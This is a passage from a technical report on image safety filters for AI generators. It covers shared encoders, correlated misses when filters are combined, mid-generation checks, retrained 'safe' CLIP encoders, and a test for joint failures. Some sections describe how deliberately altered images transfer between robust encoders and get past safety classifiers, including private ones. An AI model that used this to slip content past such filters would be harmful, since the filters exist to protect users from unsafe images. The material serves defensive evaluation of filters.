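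Newer training methods have narrowed the gap. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that a CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 56.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 33.6% on altered ones, averaged over 14 collections. Its method trains the model on altered web pictures and their accompanying text, much as CLIP was originally trained on unaltered ones. The collections and the encoder may differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

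A robust encoder also helps a vision-language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replacing LLaVA-1.5's encoder with a robust one raised its captioning score on altered images from 9.6 to 55.0 but lowered its score on ordinary ones from 100.3 to 87.6.

Ordinary variation may be a bigger problem than deliberate alteration for a filter on generated images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests of natural variation, meaning differences between pictures that nobody designed to fool a model. Classifiers already struggle with paintings and grids of small pictures, and a robust encoder could make that worse. An operator should therefore compare the two encoders on its own generated pictures before switching.

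### Weaknesses that robust encoders share

Wang and colleagues tested whether robust encoders fail on the same altered pictures. They used LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions about pictures and changed only its encoder, which was either ordinary CLIP or one of three robust versions, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. Like FARE, SimCLIP is trained without category labels. All four systems answered the 500 questions correctly before the pictures were altered. Each row of the table covers pictures altered to fool one encoder, and the figures are each system's error rates on those pictures.

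| Altered against | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Pictures altered to fool ordinary CLIP almost never fooled a robust encoder, but pictures altered to fool one robust encoder fooled others much more often. For example, pictures altered against SimCLIP fooled FARE nearly as often (11.8%) as pictures altered against FARE itself (13.8%). Attacks transferred about half as well between TeCoA and either SimCLIP or FARE, so the training method seems to affect which weaknesses remain.

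The three robust encoders all descend from CLIP, which could explain part of the overlap, but probably not all of it. Wang and colleagues tested four robust image classifiers with different designs and found that pictures altered to fool one also fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% among ordinary classifiers. They argue that robust training leads models to rely on the same parts of a picture, which leaves them open to the same changes.

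Robust encoders are still much safer than ordinary CLIP against altered pictures. Even on pictures altered to fool the encoder in use, the robust systems answered at least 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for CLIP. An operator who wants two robust encoders to back each other up also needs to know whether the same pictures fool both. Of the pictures altered to fool FARE, 13.8% fooled it and 11.6% fooled SimCLIP, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many fooled both. SimCLIP might therefore stop nearly all of the pictures that got past FARE, or only a few.

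The overlap also weakens the protection that secrecy offers. An operator may keep its robust encoder private, but pictures altered to fool a similarly trained public encoder may fool the private one too. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers strengthen each defence, try to give defences different weaknesses, and test each one on pictures altered to fool related defences. Their experiments cover object recognition and answering questions about pictures, and safety filters built on robust encoders still need the same test.

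## Combining filters so that they fail separately

An operator that runs several filters usually blocks an image if any of them flags it. Qu and colleagues say researchers commonly apply the same rule when they pair Q16 with a nudity classifier such as NudeNet. The pair had an F1 of 0.665 on the ten categories they cover together, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4V on all eleven.

That score doesn't show whether one classifier catches what the other misses. NudeNet covers only sexual content, which is outside Q16's scope. Together they cover more kinds of content than either does alone, but each kind has only one classifier meant to detect it, so neither backs up the other.

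### What the rule gains and costs

Suppose three filters each miss 20% of unsafe images and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and the operator blocks any image that at least one filter flags. If the filters' errors are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of unsafe images get through, and the operator blocks 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of safe images. If the errors are positively correlated, more unsafe images get through and the operator blocks fewer safe ones. The table also shows a stricter rule, which blocks an image only if at least two filters flag it.

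| Correlation | Any flag blocks: unsafe shown | Any flag blocks: safe blocked | Two flags block: unsafe shown | Two flags block: safe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

The middle row assumes that the three filters make identical decisions on half of the images and independent decisions on the other half. That is the simplest way to get a correlation of 0.5, and real filters could overlap differently. At that correlation, blocking an image when any filter flags it halves the misses and nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring two flags reduces both kinds of error, though it reduces misses much less.

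A group of filters can look better than a single filter just because it blocks more images. For three independent filters to have a total false-alarm rate of 5%, each could flag only about 1.7% of safe images, and the higher thresholds would make each one miss more unsafe images. A fair comparison sets the group and its best member to the same total false-alarm rate.

Combining real filters can block a large share of safe pictures. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones, while Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. If their errors were independent, blocking every picture that either one flags would miss 4.4% of the hateful pictures and block 52% of the safe ones. Their real joint miss rate is unknown but can't exceed 14.4%. Qu and colleagues found that some hateful pictures, including tattooed swastikas, got past both.

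*InGuard* tested a working system of this kind, in which either a prompt classifier or an image classifier could block a request. Across five generators, the system blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of requests where both the prompt and the unfiltered picture were safe. The test includes harmless prompts written to resemble risky ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of these blocks.

Combining near-copies of the same filter adds little, as Qu and colleagues found with GPT-4V. They asked it about each picture with three different prompts and took the majority verdict. This took three times as many queries as a single prompt, but the F1 was 0.709, no better than the 0.71 from the best prompt alone.

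### Ways to make filters different

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that guides to protecting language models recommend layering safeguards because different safeguards probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They found no earlier study that had measured whether this is true for any pair of safeguards. Image filters have the same problem, because products that look different can still share training data, labels or an encoder. The table compares seven ways to make a second check different from the first.

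| Source of difference | Shared cause of failure it removes | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another encoder | Details that one encoder loses | Labels, hard images, often overlapping web data | No reliable published count of joint misses for safety filters |
| An encoder fine-tuned for the task | Part of the common embedding | Gaps from the original training, labels | Fine-tuned copies of CLIP failed together least in a test on face pictures |
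| Other training images and labels | Gaps and labelling mistakes in one collection | The encoder, hard images | Shared data usually raised joint failure in simple models of loan and census records |
| A detector that examines regions | Small details lost in a whole-picture embedding | Anything missing from its list of objects | The mechanism only |
| A check during generation | Dependence on the finished picture | Network design, training data and labels, in InGuard's case | Accuracy close to that of a final check, with no count of joint misses |
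| Matching against known images | All learned errors, for images on the list | Every new image | Effective on copies, including resized ones |
| Human review | The encoder | Ambiguous images, gaps in the policy, images that nobody sends for review | Moderate agreement between annotators |

NudeNet's detector is an example of the fourth row. It marks exposed body parts, so a nude figure in the corner of a crowded picture can trigger a block even if the figure barely affects the embedding of the whole picture. It doesn't detect hate symbols, though, and training a detector for those would require people to mark where each symbol appears. UnsafeBench tested NudeNet's whole-picture classifier, so its results don't show how well the detector performs.

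Fingerprint matching becomes useful once someone finds an unsafe picture that every filter missed. The operator can add the picture's fingerprint to a list of blocked images and stop later copies without waiting for the filters to improve.

Human reviewers usually receive only the pictures that a filter has flagged. They can correct false alarms, but they can't find joint misses unless the operator also sends them a random sample of the pictures that passed, or users report some. Two reviewers will also often disagree. Qu and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.49 on real pictures and 0.46 on generated ones. Even so, their judgements aren't fully independent, because reviewers who follow the same policy share its gaps.

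### Checks while the picture is forming

Many current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and turn it into an ordinary picture at the end. *InGuard* checks this latent about halfway through. At time t, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is the finished picture, the generator has a partly formed latent x and predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which x should change. The detector classifies an estimate of the finished latent:

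estimate = x + (1 − t) · v

If one number in the latent is 0.4 halfway through generation and its velocity is 0.6, its estimated final value is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The generator has already computed the velocity, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. The detector's average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 points lower, depending on the generator, than that of a classifier that checked the finished picture. When the detector halted a request, the generator skipped 50% to 55.6% of its steps.

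However, the halfway detector and the finished-picture classifier both use the ConvNeXt-Base network design, with initial weights trained on ImageNet, and both learned from the same pool of 50,000 examples. Before the safety training, the researchers also trained the detector to produce features like those that an ImageNet-trained copy of the network computes from ordinary pictures. This improved the detector's F1 but also made it process pictures more like the classifier does. The two differ mainly in their input, so the detector may still miss many of the same pictures.

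The researchers used the halfway check in place of a final check, so they had no reason to count images that both checks would miss. An operator could run both, and the final check might catch a detail that appears only in the last steps, though it would add false alarms. The detector covers only sexual content, gore and five named cartoon characters, so hateful pictures would pass both checks unless the operator added another classifier.

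*FlowGuard* (2026) converts a generator's latent into a rough picture using a very small decoder with 12 to about 310,000 parameters. A single detector then checks these pictures for several generators whose latents have different formats. Pictures from the early generation steps are still very noisy, which limits how soon the check can work. One shared detector is easier to maintain than several, but an error in it could affect every generator.

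### Repairing the encoder

If several filters share an encoder, improving that encoder might help all of them. But the best-known attempts to make CLIP safer were not meant to improve filters, and a filter built on one of the modified encoders could be worse.

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, wanted search tools and generators to ignore unsafe content. They built 165,000 sets, each with a safe picture and caption and an unsafe version of both, and used them to retrain CLIP. With V for the new image encoder, V₀ for the original, x for a safe picture and x* for its unsafe version, two of the terms that training reduces are:

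redirection = −cos(V(x*), V₀(x))

preservation = −cos(V(x), V₀(x))

Redirection moves the embedding of the unsafe picture towards that of the safe one, and preservation keeps the embeddings of safe pictures where they were. Similar terms apply to captions and to picture-caption pairs.

A filter needs those embeddings to stay apart. If redirection moved the embedding of the street fight in the first section's example onto that of the boxing poster, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would pass the street fight.

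Retraining also made CLIP worse at ordinary tasks. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, attribute this partly to poorly matched pairs. For example, one caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with a caption about a cake. Their method redirects each unsafe item to the closest safe caption in the collection, along with its picture. One of its losses compares an unsafe picture's similarity to its unsafe caption, s_unsafe, with its similarity to the chosen safe caption, s_safe:

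loss = log(1 + exp(s_unsafe − s_safe))

If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the loss is 0.74, and swapping them lowers the loss to 0.64. The table shows each encoder's average accuracy on 11 ordinary classification tests. It also shows how often LLaVA gave unsafe descriptions of unsafe pictures when Yousaf and colleagues replaced its image encoder.

| LLaVA's image encoder | Unsafe descriptions, nudity | Unsafe descriptions, broader harms | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
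|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 24.2% | 74.3% |
| CLIP retrained on safe pictures only | 66.8% | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4% | 7.7% | 60.2% |

SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP lost. Retraining on a narrow collection could account for about half of the remaining 14-point loss, because retraining on safe pictures alone lowered accuracy by 7 points.

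The fall in unsafe descriptions is good for a captioning tool but a concern for a guard model. LLaVA with a repaired encoder described most of the nude pictures without mentioning the nudity, so it would probably be worse at recognising them as unsafe. The researchers tested its descriptions but not its safety verdicts, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Safe-CLIP can still help in the generator. When Poppi and colleagues used its text encoder in Stable Diffusion, the share of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged as unsafe fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on a standard set of risky prompts. With that many pictures still flagged, the generator would also need an output filter, preferably one that uses the original CLIP image encoder.

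*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to make CLIP better at recognising unsafe content. It treats unsafe content as a specific case of similar safe content and places the two in separate regions of the embedding space, which also provides a classifier without extra resources. The space is curved, and Yousaf and colleagues say that such encoders don't currently work with tools that use ordinary CLIP. Developers would therefore have to rebuild existing filters to use one.

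Companies that run their own copies of the old encoder get no benefit from a repaired version until they install it. Yousaf and colleagues could replace LLaVA's encoder with SafeR-CLIP without further training because it stays close to the original. A filter's developer would still have to recheck its thresholds, since small changes in similarity can reverse a verdict.

A developer can also improve the head without changing the encoder. Helbling and colleagues did this by adding safe, edited copies of unsafe pictures to the training data for small linear probes. The method also works for encoders that weren't trained on text, because the edit turns a written reason, such as "shows a weapon", into a visible difference between two pictures. However, every unsafe picture needs a written reason, and making the full set of pairs took about three days on four graphics processors. No change to the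 head can restore a detail that the encoder lost.

### The case for sharing an encoder

Sharing an encoder saves computation, because one pass through it serves every head. Each head needs few labelled pictures, and improving the encoder can improve every filter that uses it. Sharing can also make each filter more accurate, because a small company can use an encoder that it couldn't afford to train.

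*InGuard*'s prompt classifier reuses the generator's text encoder, so it adds only 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters, compared with 282 million for a separate text classifier. It graded sexual risk correctly on 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for the separate classifier, and raised fewer false alarms. Sharing an encoder with the generator is less risky than sharing one with another filter, because if the encoder loses an unsafe detail in the prompt, the generator doesn't receive that detail either. The generator may still add unsafe content of its own.

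Adding a filter with a different encoder helps less if that filter is weak. Suppose a filter misses 10% of unsafe images, and a second filter on the same encoder also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses. Then 6.4% of unsafe images get past both. A filter on another encoder might have misses that correlate at only 0.2 with the first filter's. If it misses 30% of unsafe images, 5.7% get past both, slightly fewer than with the shared encoder. If it misses 40%, 6.9% get past both, and the shared encoder is the better choice.

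The main reason to combine filters with different encoders is to guard against failures that nobody has found yet. A developer can repair a shared encoder only after someone notices the problem, and until then every filter that uses it may pass the same pictures. The repair itself is also a risk, because an update that made the encoder less accurate, as Safe-CLIP's training did, would affect all the filters at once. Deliberately altered pictures can also fool several models with similar encoders, even robustly trained ones.

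An operator could share one encoder across most categories and add a second, independent filter only where a miss would do the most harm. Sharing an encoder between heads for different categories, such as nudity and gore, reduces protection only a little, because a gore head wouldn't catch nudity that the nudity head missed even if the two had separate encoders.

### A test that a buyer can run

A company choosing between filters can measure how often they fail together without knowing anything about their encoders. It needs images from its own generator, labelled by at least two people under its own policy. It should leave out kinds of content that none of the filters covers, since all the filters would miss those regardless of their encoders.

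The company should also set the thresholds on safe pictures from its own service. Alotaibi and Ahmed set most of their text safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions and found that this rate didn't hold for other harmless text. The company should then run every filter on the same test pictures and record each filter's result for each picture.

Suppose the test has 1,000 unsafe and 2,000 safe pictures. Filters A and B both use CLIP, and filter C uses another encoder. A misses 150 of the unsafe pictures, B misses 200 and C misses 250. The number of unsafe pictures that two filters would both miss by chance is the product of their miss rates times 1,000, which for A and B is 0.15 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 30.

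| Filters used together | Unsafe pictures that all of them miss | Expected if independent | Ratio | Safe pictures blocked by any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 150 | not applicable | not applicable | 60 |
| A and B | 110 | 30 | 3.7 | 100 |
| A and C | 60 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 132 |
| B and C | 70 | 50 | 1.4 | 152 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 170 |

B is more accurate than C on unsafe pictures, but C works better with A because it catches 90 of the 150 pictures that A misses, while B catches only 40. B and C have the lowest ratio, but A and C together let fewer unsafe pictures through. The company should therefore choose the pair with the fewest joint misses and use the ratio to see how much the filters overlap.

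The company should also test A alone with a lower threshold. If A could block 132 safe pictures and miss 60 or fewer unsafe ones, C would add nothing.

The value of a second filter also depends on how rare unsafe pictures are. If 1 picture in 1,000 is unsafe, 100,000 pictures include 100 unsafe ones. Adding C to A would stop nine more of them and block about 3,600 more safe pictures, or about 400 for each extra unsafe picture stopped. Adding B to A instead would block about 500 safe pictures for each extra unsafe one, and adding B to A and C would block about 950. At those rates, the company might automatically block only the pictures that A flags and send those that only C flags to a human reviewer.

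The test needs enough unsafe pictures to distinguish a real overlap from chance. With 1,000 pictures, 60 joint misses against an expected 37.5 is too large a gap to be luck. With 100 pictures and the same rates, the company would find about 6 joint misses against an expected 4, which could easily happen by chance.

Someone who didn't label the test pictures should then examine the 40 that all three filters missed. Some may be safe pictures mislabeled as unsafe, which would make the filters seem to fail together more often than they do. If many of the rest show the same thing, such as a hate symbol on clothing, the company can add a detector for it. The company should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates its filter, because the new version may use the same encoder as one of the others.
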